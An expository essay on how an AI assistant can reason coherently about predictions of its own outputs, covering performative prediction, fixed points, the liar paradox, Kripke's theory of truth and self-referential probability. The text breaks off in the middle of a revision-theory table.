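# How an AI can reason coherently about predictions of its own future outputs

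## How a prediction about an output can change that output

A self-prediction is a statement a system makes about what it will later output or do. People make such statements all the time ("I'll be there by six"), and users and developers now ask AI systems to predict which option they will choose, how often they will give way under pressure, and what they will conclude after thinking for longer. Many of these are ordinary forecasts, whose accuracy depends on how well the system models its own habits. But when the prediction is one of the causes of the output, even a system with a perfect model of its habits may be unable to make a prediction that stays correct once made. Logicians met this problem in sentences that refer to their own truth, economists in published forecasts that move the markets they describe, and computer scientists in programs that take predictions about themselves as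 input.

For example, a company buys a part from one of two suppliers, A or B, and its AI assistant will recommend one tomorrow. Today a manager asks the assistant for the probability p that it will recommend A. The assistant will see p before it makes the recommendation. What probability should it give?

### Where the forecast goes

A prediction can change the output it predicts if the assistant later reads it or if people act on it. Suppose that, unlike in the example, the manager writes p on a slip of paper and deletes the exchange, and nobody acts on the slip. The forecast may still be wrong, but making it doesn't affect the output, because nothing the assistant reads tomorrow depends on it. In the example itself, the number stays in the file that the assistant reads tomorrow, and the assistant may follow it, give it less weight or deliberately go against it. People can also act on p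 when the assistant never sees it again. For example, the manager reads "0.8 for A", opens negotiations with A and gets a discount. The next day the assistant compares prices and finds A cheaper.

The first two cases differ because of how a language model produces text. The model uses the text so far, called its context, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A sampling step picks one token at random according to those probabilities, the program appends it to the context, and the computation runs again. The answer therefore depends on the model's parameters (the numbers set by training), the context, and chance. If the line "probability of A: 0.8" is in tomorrow's context, it can shift the probability of every token that follows. Otherwise, it can affect the answer only if someone has acted on it.

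*Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a study of self-knowledge in language models, includes a test that asks a model for the first, second or third word it would output if it answered a given question normally. If the normal answer comes from a fresh conversation, this is the first case, and the only issue is how accurately the model can predict its own output.

Training meant to improve a model's self-predictions can also change its outputs, though more slowly, through its parameters. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples, which adjusts the parameters so that similar outputs become more probable. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour to see whether their self-predictions would improve. The predictions improved for the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour, so the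 tuned model was partly describing how it behaved before the training.

The third case is the oldest in the literature. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false description of a situation that provokes the behaviour that makes it true. The philosophical article *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* breaks the process into stages: somebody must treat the prediction as credible, somebody must use it, and the thing it describes must be sensitive to that use. Using the prediction can change the outcome itself, as when the manager's negotiations change the facts that the assistant will weigh. Or it can change only how somebody records the outcome, as when the assistant writes an evenly balanced memo and the manager, who expects A, reads it as a recommendation for A. The article's policing example is at least partly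 of this second kind: a forecast of crime in a district brings extra patrols, which record more crime whatever the underlying rate.

A prediction that influences the outcome it describes, by any of these routes, is a performative prediction.

### The reaction function

The same notation describes all three cases. Let f(p) be the probability that the assistant recommends A after stating the forecast p. The function f, called the reaction function, averages over all other uncertainty, such as tomorrow's prices and sampling randomness. If the forecast has no influence, f is constant. For example, if the probability of A is 0.7 whatever the assistant says today, then 0.7 is the correct forecast.

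When an event's probability f(p) depends on the stated prediction p, a correct prediction has to satisfy f(p) = p. Such a prediction is called a fixed point, and it remains correct after the system has stated it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses fixed points as its standard of honesty for these forecasters, because if nothing keeps p close to f(p), a reader who hears "0.8" learns very little about how likely the event now is.

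Four reaction functions cover most of what can happen. The table gives the probability of A that follows each of three announcements.

| Reaction function | After p = 0.2 | After p = 0.5 | After p = 0.8 | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| f(p) = 1 − p | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| f(p) = p | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | every value |
| f(p) = 1 if p < 1/2, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

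In the first row, the assistant has some reasons of its own and also gives weight to its earlier forecast. Solving p = 0.3 + 0.5p gives a fixed point of 0.6. A forecast 0.2 above the fixed point produces a probability only 0.1 above it, so errors shrink.

The second assistant tends to act against its forecast. Perhaps the company has told it not to let the buyers grow dependent on one supplier, so the more firmly it has predicted A, the more often it picks B. The only forecast that remains accurate after it is announced is a probability of 0.5.

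In the third row, A and B are equally good, and the assistant uses its forecast to break the tie, recommending A exactly as often as it said it would. Every forecast is then correct, but this means that accuracy no longer constrains the answer. Whatever leads the assistant to forecast 0.9 rather than 0.1 in effect determines which supplier it recommends.

The last assistant has instructions to prove its forecast wrong. If the forecast probability p that it will recommend A is below 1/2, it recommends A, so the true probability is 1. If p is 1/2 or higher, it recommends B, so the true probability is 0. Every value of p is therefore wrong.

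Some cases have several fixed points, though not every prediction is one. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, for readers who will withdraw their money if they believe a prediction of a run. In this example, the reaction function has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The middle one is unstable, because announcing slightly less than 0.6 makes the actual probability lower than the announced one, and announcing slightly more makes it higher. A run is unlikely at 0.1 and likely at 0.9, and a forecaster could truthfully announce either.

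### The liar and the truth-teller

The third and fourth reaction functions have counterparts in logic that are much older than computers. One is the truth-teller, a sentence that says of itself that it is true. Whichever truth value we assume for it, evaluating what it says gives the same value back, as in f(p) = p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* explains that both classical truth values are therefore consistent, and nothing in the sentence decides between them.

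The liar sentence is "This sentence is not true." If it is true, then what it states is the case, so it is not true. If it is not true, then that is what it states, so it is true. Each truth value implies the other, so neither can be assigned consistently.

With only the values 0 (false) and 1 (true) available, the second and fourth reaction functions both behave exactly like the liar, since each turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If probabilities are allowed, the second function, 1 − p, has a consistent solution that classical logic lacks, because it returns 0.5 when p is 0.5. Probabilities don't remove the paradox entirely, though, because the fourth function still has no such solution. It describes the probabilistic form of the liar, "my probability is below 1/2", where "my" refers to the sentence itself. If the sentence is given a probability below 1/2, it is true and should have had probability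 1, and if it is given 1/2 or more, it is false and should have had probability 0.

### Why a continuous reaction always leaves a correct answer

Unlike the first three functions, the fourth jumps at 1/2. The jump matters because a continuous f must have a fixed point. This can be seen on a graph of f(p) against p, with both axes running from 0 to 1 and a diagonal from the bottom-left corner to the top-right. The fixed points are where the curve meets the diagonal, since f(p) = p there. Because f(p) is a probability, the curve must start on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and end on or below it at p = 1, so a continuous curve has to meet the diagonal somewhere. In symbols, f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so if f is continuous, the difference must be exactly 0 for some p from 0 to 1.

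The fourth function is discontinuous. Its graph runs along the top of the square until p reaches 1/2, then jumps to the bottom and continues there, so it passes from above the diagonal to below it without touching it.

With a third supplier, the forecast becomes a list of probabilities, and the argument can no longer be drawn in a square. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, shows that a fixed point still exists for any continuous reaction with a finite number of outcomes. Neither argument shows that the fixed point is unique. One sufficient condition for uniqueness is that the distance between the probabilities resulting from any two forecasts is at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of the distance between the forecasts. The first function meets this condition because its slope is 0.5.

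In his 1928 thesis, Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting is in general impossible because a public forecast can defeat itself (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). Economists answered him in 1954 by using Brouwer's theorem to prove the existence result. Herbert Simon did so for election polls that sway voters, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, did so for prices.

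Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains the second of these models. A forecaster publishes a price P. Suppliers base their expectations partly on P and plan accordingly, so the resulting market price is a function R(P). If R is continuous and bounded, there is a P for which R(P) = P, and a forecaster who publishes that price will be right even though suppliers have reacted to it. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the serious difficulties in predicting social events are those of making private, unpublished predictions.

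That refutes Morgenstern's claim in its general form. But as Palacio-Vera points out, a forecaster who wants to use the result has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and each degree of belief gives a different correct answer. In the supplier example, suppose the assistant gives its old forecast half the weight it expected to, so that the true reaction is 0.3 + 0.25p. The fixed point is then 0.4. If the assistant announces 0.6 because it wrongly assumes the first function, the probability of A turns out to be 0.45.

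The assumption of continuity also excludes some realistic cases. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) objected to Simon that voters may react to who is ahead and not to the exact margin. Suppose a candidate would get 55 per cent of the vote, but a tenth of the electorate deserts any candidate whom the polls show winning. The candidate then gets 45 per cent if the published forecast is above 50 and 55 per cent otherwise, so no forecast is correct. If only three per cent deserted, a forecast of 52 would be correct. The result jumps at 50 per cent because that is where the forecast changes from a loss to a win. An assistant that reads the predicted probability of its own output as "probably A" or "probably B" could easily have a jump at the same point.

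Even in well-behaved markets, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Jordan (1980) found this in *On the predictability of economic events*, which continued Grunberg and Modigliani's inquiry using a model of exchange under uncertainty.

If the contrary assistant's reaction changes continuously instead of jumping, the theorem again guarantees a fixed point, where the announced probability equals the true one. This guarantee is of little practical use if a small error in the announcement makes it badly wrong. Suppose the probability that the assistant produces the output falls in a straight line from 1 when the announced probability is 0.49 to 0 when it is 0.51. The fixed point is exactly 0.5, but announcing 0.505 makes the true probability 0.25.

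### A program that does the opposite

The contrary assistant can also be written as a program, and then it yields a general limit on prediction. Let Predict be any program that takes the code of another program and announces A or B as the recommendation that this program will print. Build a second program, Contrary, that works as follows:

1. It obtains a copy of its own code. (Kleene's recursion theorem, a basic result about computation, guarantees that such programs exist.)
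2. It runs Predict on that code and reads the announcement.
3. If the announcement is A, it prints B. If the announcement is B, it prints A.

Predict cannot correctly predict what Contrary will print. Contrary runs Predict on Contrary's own code, and because Predict is deterministic, Contrary gets the same prediction we do. If the prediction is A, Contrary prints B, and if it is B, Contrary prints A. If Predict never returns either, it has not made a prediction. Since Predict could have been any program, no program correctly predicts the output of every program.

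This is a diagonal argument, a pattern of proof that Cantor introduced in 1891 and that Gödel and Turing used for their impossibility results in the 1930s. *Physical unknowables* gives the better-known related argument, in which the contrary program runs a supposed test for whether programs ever halt and, when the test predicts that it will halt, goes into an endless loop. The argument also works without an endless loop. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) applies it to a laboratory experiment. A predictor has to name, before a deadline, the bit that the experiment will record, and a controller reads the named bit and adjusts the apparatus to record the other one. The paper credits the earlier formal result to Wolpert and attributes the obstruction to self-reference, not to quantum indeterminacy.

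If Contrary receives the announcement as input, it doesn't need the first two steps. It becomes a one-line program that reads a letter and prints the other letter, which makes any predictor's announcement wrong. But if Contrary has to compute the announcement itself, it must contain a copy of Predict, so each predictor requires a different Contrary.

The argument rules out only a predictor that is right about *every* program when the programs can read what it announces. A predictor could still be right about nearly all the programs anyone cares to run, and the argument does not apply to an assistant whose reaction is 0.3 + 0.5p.

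This problem is also separate from the amount of computation self-simulation requires. The surest way to find out what a program will do is to run it, but then the prediction takes about as long as the program itself. *Undecidability everywhere?* separately points out that even a simulation that could in principle settle the answer might not finish soon enough to be useful, and that a finite predictor has even more difficulty when it tries to predict itself. Faster hardware reduces the delay without resolving the problem with Contrary, while removing the forecast resolves that problem but doesn't make simulation any faster. A task in *Me, Myself, and π* isolates the computational difficulty by giving a model an ethical dilemma and asking it to forecast, without solving the dilemma first, the probabilities it would report after step-by-step reasoning.

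An assistant that will see its own forecast can avoid an endless regress of self-simulation by simulating only its reaction to trial forecasts. If it knows that this reaction is a straight line, two trials are enough. For the first function, f(0) = 0.3 and f(1) = 0.8, so f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, and solving f(p) = p gives 0.6.

### Scriven's chooser and the reply

In the diagonal argument, it is no surprise that the prediction fails when its subject is told what it is. Scriven wanted to show something stronger about people, that in some situations even a *secret* prediction of a choice cannot be both rational and correct. He imagined a chooser whose dominant wish is to falsify a certain predictor's predictions. The chooser knows all the information the predictor uses and can draw any conclusion from it before choosing. If the information implies that the chooser will take option a, the chooser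 can infer that this is the prediction and take something else. So either the information contained a falsehood or it did not imply a prediction.

Keeping a prediction secret does not stop the chooser from defying it, because the chooser can work out the prediction without hearing it. Scriven wrote, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." He thought the result also held for computers, since it is easy to program a motive to defy the prediction and to give the predicting and choosing machines the same information.

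Scriven also considered whether the predictor could forecast percentages instead, and replied that a chooser can falsify those too. If told that they will pick from some group of options r per cent of the time, they pick from it 100 − r per cent of the time. But this is the second reaction function, 1 − p, and it makes a forecast of 50 per cent correct. To falsify every percentage, the chooser needs a reaction function with a jump, like the one Scriven used against Simon.

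Lewis and Richardson made the more damaging criticism a year later, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. They pointed out that the argument needs the predictor and the chooser to both have enough computing power at once. The predictor must be able to finish its calculation, or the failure shows only that this predictor was inadequate. The chooser must be able to finish duplicating that calculation, or they have no prediction to defy. But the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. To predict a chooser who will calculate for an hour, the predictor has to take that hour of calculation into account, and to duplicate the result, the chooser has to get through everything the predictor did. Scriven tacitly assumed that some pair of amounts satisfies both requirements. Lewis and Richardson named this assumption the Compatibility Premise and found no reason to accept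 it. If it is false, either the chooser runs out of computing power first and the prediction succeeds, or the predictor runs out first and can only guess.

A common first response to Scriven is that the predictor should work out the prediction and then reverse it. Lewis and Richardson reply on his behalf that however many times the predictor reverses it, the chooser can duplicate the calculation and act against the final prediction. They also consider a chooser with no limit on calculation, who waits until the predictor has finished. But if choosers can be unlimited, predictors can be too. Unless the Compatibility Premise holds after all, the two would then calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson do not accept as possible even in principle.

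What survives is a claim with its quantifiers in a weaker order. For every predictor there is some possible chooser whom that predictor cannot predict. Scriven wanted one chooser who defeats all predictors. The two versions of Contrary differ in the same way, and the reply seems to me-

rit acceptance as far as secret predictions go. For an assistant that finds the forecast in its context, though, the Compatibility Premise is beside the point. It has nothing to duplicate, because the number is already there to read.

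### What a system can do about it

The simplest response is to withhold the prediction from anyone who could defy it. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) describes two ways to do this and still prove afterwards that the prediction was right: put it in a sealed envelope, or publish it in encrypted form and release the key once the choice is over. This restores the first case, but the manager who asked for p presumably wanted to plan with it, which is impossible if nobody may read it until the day after.

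A system can also decline to give the troublesome question any value, as Kripke's theory of truth does with the liar sentence by using a least fixed point. Declining can still have an influence. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) counts a refusal as one more possible answer, with its own reaction, which serves as the baseline for a recipient who has learned nothing.

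The system can also revise its forecast by treating f(p) as the next forecast, applying f again, and checking whether the sequence settles. Or it can randomise its announcement. Perdomo proves that randomised forecasts can match outcomes on average, as judged by a chosen set of statistical tests, even when the reaction to the forecast is discontinuous. He also gives an efficient way to find such forecasts, which was missing from the 1954 work, and shows that forecasts that pass these tests may explain none of the variation in outcomes.

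Finally, the system can report a range of probabilities instead of a single number. This appeals to Heitzig because a range can include several fixed points, so the system doesn't have to choose among them. The assistant then needs a reaction function for ranges as well as for numbers, since it will also read a range such as "between 0.4 and 0.7" before it recommends a supplier. The range "between 0 and 1" is correct for every assistant, including the contrary one, but only because it excludes nothing, so it gives the manager no information about which supplier to expect.

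## Leaving some predictions without a value

An assistant that declines some questions about itself needs a rule for which ones to decline. If it declined every question that mentioned its own answers, it would reject harmless ones, such as whether the price comparison it gave last week was true. Saul Kripke's theory of truth provides a rule that lets it answer the harmless questions. Kripke devised the theory in response to the logician Alfred Tarski, who had used the liar sentence to show that truth in a language cannot, in general, be defined within that language.

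### Tarski's problem

Tarski began by requiring that "snow is white" be true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence. Suppose a language obeys classical logic, in which every sentence is either true or false, and has a predicate "true" that meets this condition for all the language's own sentences. If the language can refer to its sentences, it can contain the liar, for which the condition becomes "the liar is true if and only if it is not true." Neither truth value satisfies this, so the language cannot have such a predicate, which is Tarski's undefinability result.

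Banning self-reference would not help much, because Kurt Gödel showed how to build self-referring sentences out of ordinary arithmetic. The result still depends on a liar sentence, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the revision theory describes a small artificial language that has names for all its own sentences and a classical truth predicate, but contains no liar sentence.

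Tarski avoided the problem with a hierarchy of languages. A sentence about prices belongs to the lowest level. The statement that this sentence is true belongs to the next level up and uses that level's own word for "true". Each level's word for "true" applies only to sentences at lower levels.

Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, objected that speakers usually cannot know which level they need. In his example, John Dean says that everything Nixon has said about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean. In Tarski's hierarchy, each statement would have to be at a higher level than the other, which is impossible. Yet we can often work out who is right. If Dean has said at least one other true thing about Watergate, Nixon's statement is false. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate was false too, Dean's statement is true. Two AI systems that review each other's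 reports could easily make such a pair of claims.

Equally ordinary remarks become paradoxical when the facts are less favorable. Suppose Jones's only remark about Watergate is that most of what Nixon says about it is false. Suppose also that Nixon says, "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true," and that his other statements about Watergate are evenly split between true and false. Jones's remark is then true if and only if it is false. Its wording doesn't reveal this, and Kripke concluded that no test of form or meaning could identify the paradoxical sentences in advance. A filter that reads only the text of the questions an assistant is asked would fail to identify the paradoxical ones for the same reason.

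### Settling sentences in rounds

Kripke's answer was to let the word "true" be only partly defined. It applies to some sentences, fails to apply to others, and for the rest leaves the matter open. He then needed rules for compound sentences whose parts may lack a value, and took them from the logician Stephen Kleene. These are the strong Kleene rules for "not" and "or":

| A | not A |
|---|---|
| true | false |
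| false | true |
| no value | no value |

| A or B | B true | B false | B no value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true | true | true | true |
| A false | true | false | no value |
| A no value | true | no value | no value |

A compound sentence gets a value as soon as the known values of its parts determine it. "Snow is white or the liar is true" is true because its first half is true. A sentence joined by "and" is false if one part is false, even if the other part has no value. "Every" behaves like a long "and", and "some" like a long "or". Kripke insisted that "no value" is not a third truth value, just as an undefined expression in arithmetic is not an extra number.

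The construction starts with two empty lists, one for truths and one for falsehoods. In each round we evaluate every sentence by the strong Kleene rules. Parts that don't mention truth get their values from the facts. A part of the form "S is true" is true if S is on the list of truths, false if S is on the list of falsehoods, and otherwise has no value. At the end of the round we add the newly settled sentences to the lists and start the next round. Kripke compares this to teaching the word "true" to somebody who has never heard it, by telling them to call a sentence true exactly when they would be willing to assert it.

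Suppose supplier A quotes €40 for the part and supplier B quotes €45. The manager asks the assistant four questions about its own answers. We can treat a "yes" as asserting the corresponding sentence.

- The price question: "Would it be true for you to say that A's quote is lower than B's?"
- The chain: "Which of your two predictions is true?" The assistant has predicted that "yes" will be a true answer to the price question, and then, perhaps out of caution, that this prediction will not be true.
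- The truth-teller: "Is 'yes' a true answer to this question?"
- The liar: "Is 'yes' an untrue answer to this question?"

| Sentence | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's quote is lower than B's | true | true | true | true |
| "Yes" to the price question | none | true | true | true |
| First prediction in the chain | none | none | true | true |
| Second prediction in the chain | none | none | none | false |
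| "Yes" to the truth-teller | none | none | none | none |
| "Yes" to the liar | none | none | none | none |

The price question gets a value one round after the fact it depends on, and each prediction gets one only after the sentence before it does. The truth-teller and the liar each depend on their own value, so neither ever gets one. Even after many rounds, we can't call the truth-teller "not true" just because it isn't on the list of truths. Under Kripke's instruction, we may deny that a sentence is true only when we would deny the sentence itself.

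Kripke uses this process to define "grounded", a term that philosophers had used loosely. A sentence is grounded if it eventually receives a value in the rounds, which means its truth value can be traced back to facts that don't involve the word "true". The price question and both predictions are grounded. Whether a sentence is grounded can depend on the facts, as with Jones and Nixon.

### Why the rounds come to an end

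Later rounds never change a value assigned in an earlier one. The strong Kleene rules give a compound a value only when its settled parts guarantee that value, so assigning values to the other parts can't change it. Let Φ be the operation that takes one assignment of values to the next, and write x ≤ y if y keeps all the values in x and perhaps adds some. Then Φ is monotone: if x ≤ y, then Φ(x) ≤ Φ(y).

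Finitely many rounds may not be enough. In the endless sequence "snow is white", "'snow is white' is true", and so on, each sentence gets its value in some finite round, but "every sentence in this sequence is true" can get its value only after all of them have. Kripke therefore pools the results of all the finite rounds and continues from there, pooling again at each later limit of this kind. Each round that changes anything settles at least one more sentence, so the process must eventually stop. It has then reached a fixed point, which here is a whole assignment of values to sentences rather than a single number.

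The Knaster-Tarski theorem gives the same conclusion without counting rounds. It states that a monotone operation has a least fixed point whenever it acts on a complete lattice, an ordered collection in which every group of members has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. Kripke's assignments form such a collection if we also admit ones that mark a sentence as both true and false. The proof is short:

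1. Call an assignment x closed if Φ(x) ≤ x, so that another round adds nothing to it. The assignment that marks everything as both true and false is closed, so there is at least one.
2. Let m be the greatest lower bound of all the closed assignments. For each closed x we have m ≤ x, so Φ(m) ≤ Φ(x) ≤ x. This puts Φ(m) below every closed assignment, and therefore Φ(m) ≤ m.
3. Applying Φ to both sides gives Φ(Φ(m)) ≤ Φ(m), so Φ(m) is itself closed and m ≤ Φ(m). Hence Φ(m) = m.
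4. Every fixed point is closed, so m lies below all of them.

Rounds that start from empty lists never mark a sentence both ways, so neither does m.

There are larger fixed points too. If we list the truth-teller as true before the first round, it stays true in every round, and the same holds if we list it as false. It can therefore be true, false or neither, depending on which fixed point we choose. The liar has no value in any consistent fixed point, because the next round would reverse any value we gave it. The least fixed point leaves both without a value. This seems to me right for the truth-teller, since an assistant that answered "yes" or "no" would be choosing the answer while presenting it as something it had found out.

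### From truth values to ranges

The manager wants a probability, which the construction so far cannot supply. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) extends it with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. In each world the agent gives every world a weight, and these weights represent its credences, or degrees of belief. For example, someone draws a ball from an urn with 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls, and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If the ball is blue, the agent gives half its weight to the blue world and half to the red one. The first round of the construction settles which worlds have a blue ball. The second settles that the agent's credence in "blue" is 1/2, and the third settles that the agent is certain it has that credence.

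The sentence "S has probability at least r" becomes true once the worlds where S is already true have a combined weight of at least r. It becomes false once the worlds where S is already false weigh more than 1 − r, because the remaining worlds then weigh less than r. Otherwise it has no value. Suppose there are three equally weighted worlds, and S is true in one, false in another and has no value in the third. Then "at least 0.3" is true, "at least 0.7" is false and "at least 0.5" has no value, so we know only that the probability of S lies between 1/3 and 2/3. These rules are also monotone, so a least fixed point exists, where grounded sentences have a single probability and the liar has the whole range from 0 to 1.

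We can apply the same rules to the supplier forecast. Suppose that tomorrow the assistant draws a random number between 0 and 1 and recommends A if the number is below 0.3 + 0.5p and B otherwise, where p is its credence that it will recommend A. Each possible draw is a world. Whatever p is, a draw below 0.3 leads to A and a draw above 0.8 leads to B, so p must lie between 0.3 and 0.8. Given that range, draws below 0.45 lead to A and draws above 0.7 lead to B, so p must lie between 0.45 and 0.7. The next range is 0.525 to 0.65, and the ranges converge on 0.6, the fixed point of this reaction function.

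The result is worse for the assistant with the reaction 1 − p. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, no draw is decisive, so the first round decides no draws and the range stays at 0 to 1 in every later round. A forecast of 0.5 would be correct, but it belongs to a larger fixed point, which the rounds cannot reach from empty lists. A prediction left blank in the least fixed point may therefore still have a correct forecast.

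### What the blanks cost

The most obvious loss is the law of excluded middle, the principle that every sentence of the form "A or not A" is true. By the table for "or", "the liar is true or it is not" has no value because neither half has one. In Campbell-Moore's theory its lower probability is 0, whereas in ordinary probability theory its probability would have to be 1. The contradiction "the liar is true and it is not" has an upper probability of 1, so the agent can't rule it out.

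The problem affects sentences other than the liar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) points out that strong Kleene logic has valid inferences but no logical truths. If we read "if A then B" as usual, as "not A or B", then both "if A then A" and "if A is true, then A" can lack a value. Tarski's condition therefore still works as a rule for passing from one sentence to another, but not as a statement that holds for every sentence. Hartry Field has since added a stronger conditional to Kripke's framework to repair this, but the resulting theory is much more complicated.

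Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap, who developed the rival revision theory, object that "every sentence is either true or not true" has no value in the strong Kleene least fixed point, even when the language contains no circular reference. The sentence applies to itself, so it can't become true until it already has a value, and no other sentence can make it false. An assistant that follows these rules could not affirm that every sentence is either true or not true, even if all its other statements were about ordinary subjects such as prices.

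Supervaluation recovers much of this. It makes a sentence with gaps true if the sentence is true under every admissible way of filling the gaps with ordinary truth values. "The liar is true or it is not" is true under every filling, so it is true even though neither half is. The scheme is still monotone, and Speranski's *On Kripke's theory of truth* states that any monotone scheme leads to a least fixed point.

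*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) applies the idea to credences by using a set of ordinary probability functions instead of one. If we take one of these functions as the agent's credences, it determines which sentences would be true in each world, and this determines a new function. A set is stable if applying this step to every function in it gives back the same set. Suppose Alice's boss will promote her if and only if her credence that she'll be promoted is below 1/2. As with the contrary assistant, no single number is stable. But the set {0, 1} is stable, because the step turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.

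In another of Campbell-Moore's examples, a person will be able to do a handstand if and only if their credence that they can is at least 1/2. This is a version of the truth-teller, and its stable sets are {0}, {1} and {0, 1}. A stable set can also contain values between 0 and 1. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that B is out of stock. If it is, the contrary assistant has to recommend A; otherwise, it does the opposite of its forecast. The strong Kleene rules give a range from 0.1 to 1. The only stable set is {0.1, 1}, because a forecast of 0.1 for A makes the assistant certain to recommend A, and a forecast of 1 reduces the probability that it will to 0.1.

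Some philosophers represent beliefs by sets of probability functions, called imprecise credences, because evidence is often too vague to support an exact number. Campbell-Moore gives a different reason to use them. In cases like Alice's, a set can be stable when no single function is. Each function in the set is an ordinary probability function, so the agent is certain that the liar sentence is either true or not true. The stable sets often have gaps, though. Many defenders of imprecise credences want a set that contains 0 and 1 to contain everything in between, but in Alice's case no credence would recommend 0.5.

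Jack Spencer raised a more serious difficulty, which Campbell-Moore reports and leaves open. If Alice's state of mind is the whole set, and she knows her own mind, then she should be able to recognise that it is the whole set. But once the language can describe such sets, the conflict the set was meant to remove comes back.

### The strengthened liar

The same problem had already affected Kripke's original theory, in which the liar has no value. A sentence without a value is not true, which is what the liar says of itself, so the liar seems to be true after all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Liar Paradox*, Bas van Fraassen introduced the name "strengthened liar" in 1968 for the sentence that says it is "not true" rather than "false". Later writers have more often used the name for this second stage of the paradox, in which someone uses the proposed solution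 to build a new liar. For the assistant, the new question would be "Is 'yes' either an untrue answer to this question or one that has no value?"

Kripke's language avoids the contradiction because it cannot express the fact that the liar is not true. In the least fixed point, the sentence "the liar is not true" has no value, just like the liar itself. Calling the liar "neither true nor false" doesn't help, since the strong Kleene rules make this equivalent to calling it both. Gupta and Belnap show what would happen if we added a "not" that turns "no value" into "true". A sentence could then be true because another sentence had no value, and become false once that sentence was given one. The operation would no longer be monotone, and a liar built with the new "not" would leave it without any fixed point.

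Philosophers have answered this in several ways. Vann McGee, Terence Parsons and Scott Soames in effect hold that the liar's failure to be true is a further fact, which the word "true" was never required to express. Field adds an operator "determinately" and describes the liar as not determinately true. This allows a new sentence, "This sentence is not determinately true", so he supplies infinitely many such operators, each stronger than the last. Contextualists such as Tyler Burge and Charles Parsons treat the return of the paradox as the central problem. They hold that what "true" covers shifts with the context, so we can call the liar untrue in a later context without contradicting what we said in the earlier one.

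Campbell-Moore's 2015 theory uses a more technical method common among Kripke's followers. After the rounds finish, it "closes off" the result by counting every unsettled sentence as one to which "true" does not apply. Ordinary logic then holds for the finished description, which includes the statement that the liar is not true. But that statement is the liar itself, so the description contains a sentence to which its own word "true" does not apply. Tarski's condition fails for that sentence, and his hierarchy partly returns, with a single step between the rounds and the description of their result.

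I think the most useful reply for an assistant is one that the encyclopedia's main article mentions in passing, that rejecting a claim is different from accepting its negation. The assistant can decline to answer the liar question without asserting that "yes" would be untrue. But it can't explain its refusal in the same vocabulary and have the explanation count as one of its true answers. A separate program that checks the assistant's answers could give the explanation, as long as the assistant isn't also asked about that program's verdicts.

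### Blank predictions and actual outputs

The assistant still has to do something when a sentence is left without a value. Asked for p, it will print a number, a range or a refusal, and tomorrow it will recommend a supplier. Heitzig's treatment of refusals implies that the refusal can affect the recommendation. Suppose the contrary assistant's instructions also tell it to recommend A when there is no forecast. Declining to forecast then guarantees that it will recommend A. The manager and the assistant can both work this out, but if the assistant announces a forecast of 1, it will recommend B.

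A question can be grounded and still be impossible for the assistant to answer correctly. Consider "Will you do anything other than answer 'yes' to this question?" The question is about what the assistant will print and doesn't mention truth, so the assistant's response settles the correct answer. If the assistant prints "yes", that answer is false. If it prints "no" or declines, the correct answer was "yes". Anyone who reads the exchange afterwards can give the correct answer, which isn't possible with the liar sentence. Declining is the assistant's best response, since both "yes" and "no" would be false.

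## Revising a prediction step by step

Kripke's rounds begin with no truth values and only add them, while the revision theory of truth begins with a guess about every sentence and lets later steps overturn it. Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta independently developed the theory and published it in 1982, and Gupta and Nuel Belnap gave it its standard form in a 1993 book. They started from how people reason about the liar, going back and forth between "true" and "not true". Most theories of truth try to stop this reasoning at some point, but revision theorists let it continue and study the pattern it makes.

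### The revision rule

A hypothesis sorts every sentence of a language into "true" or "not true". We can start with any hypothesis, even one that counts "snow is white" as not true. To revise it, we read the word "true" as "true according to the old hypothesis", evaluate every sentence by ordinary two-valued logic, and record the results as the new hypothesis. Sentences that don't mention truth get their correct values at the first step, whatever the starting hypothesis. Repeating this step produces a revision sequence.

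The rule is Tarski's condition with a delay, so a sentence counts as true at one step if and only if it held at the step before. The liar sentence is therefore true at the next step if and only if it is not true at this one, which makes its value alternate without contradiction. Gupta and Belnap regard Tarski's conditions, taken together, as a circular definition of truth, because the sentence on the right-hand side of a condition may itself contain the word "true". The revision rule is their account of how to use circular definitions.

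The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a group of three sentences:

1. The second sentence is true or the third sentence is true.
2. The first sentence is true.
3. The first sentence is not true.

Here is what happens from one arbitrary start, with the liar added for comparison.

| Sentence | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | not true | true | true | true | true |
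| Second | true | not true | true | true | true |
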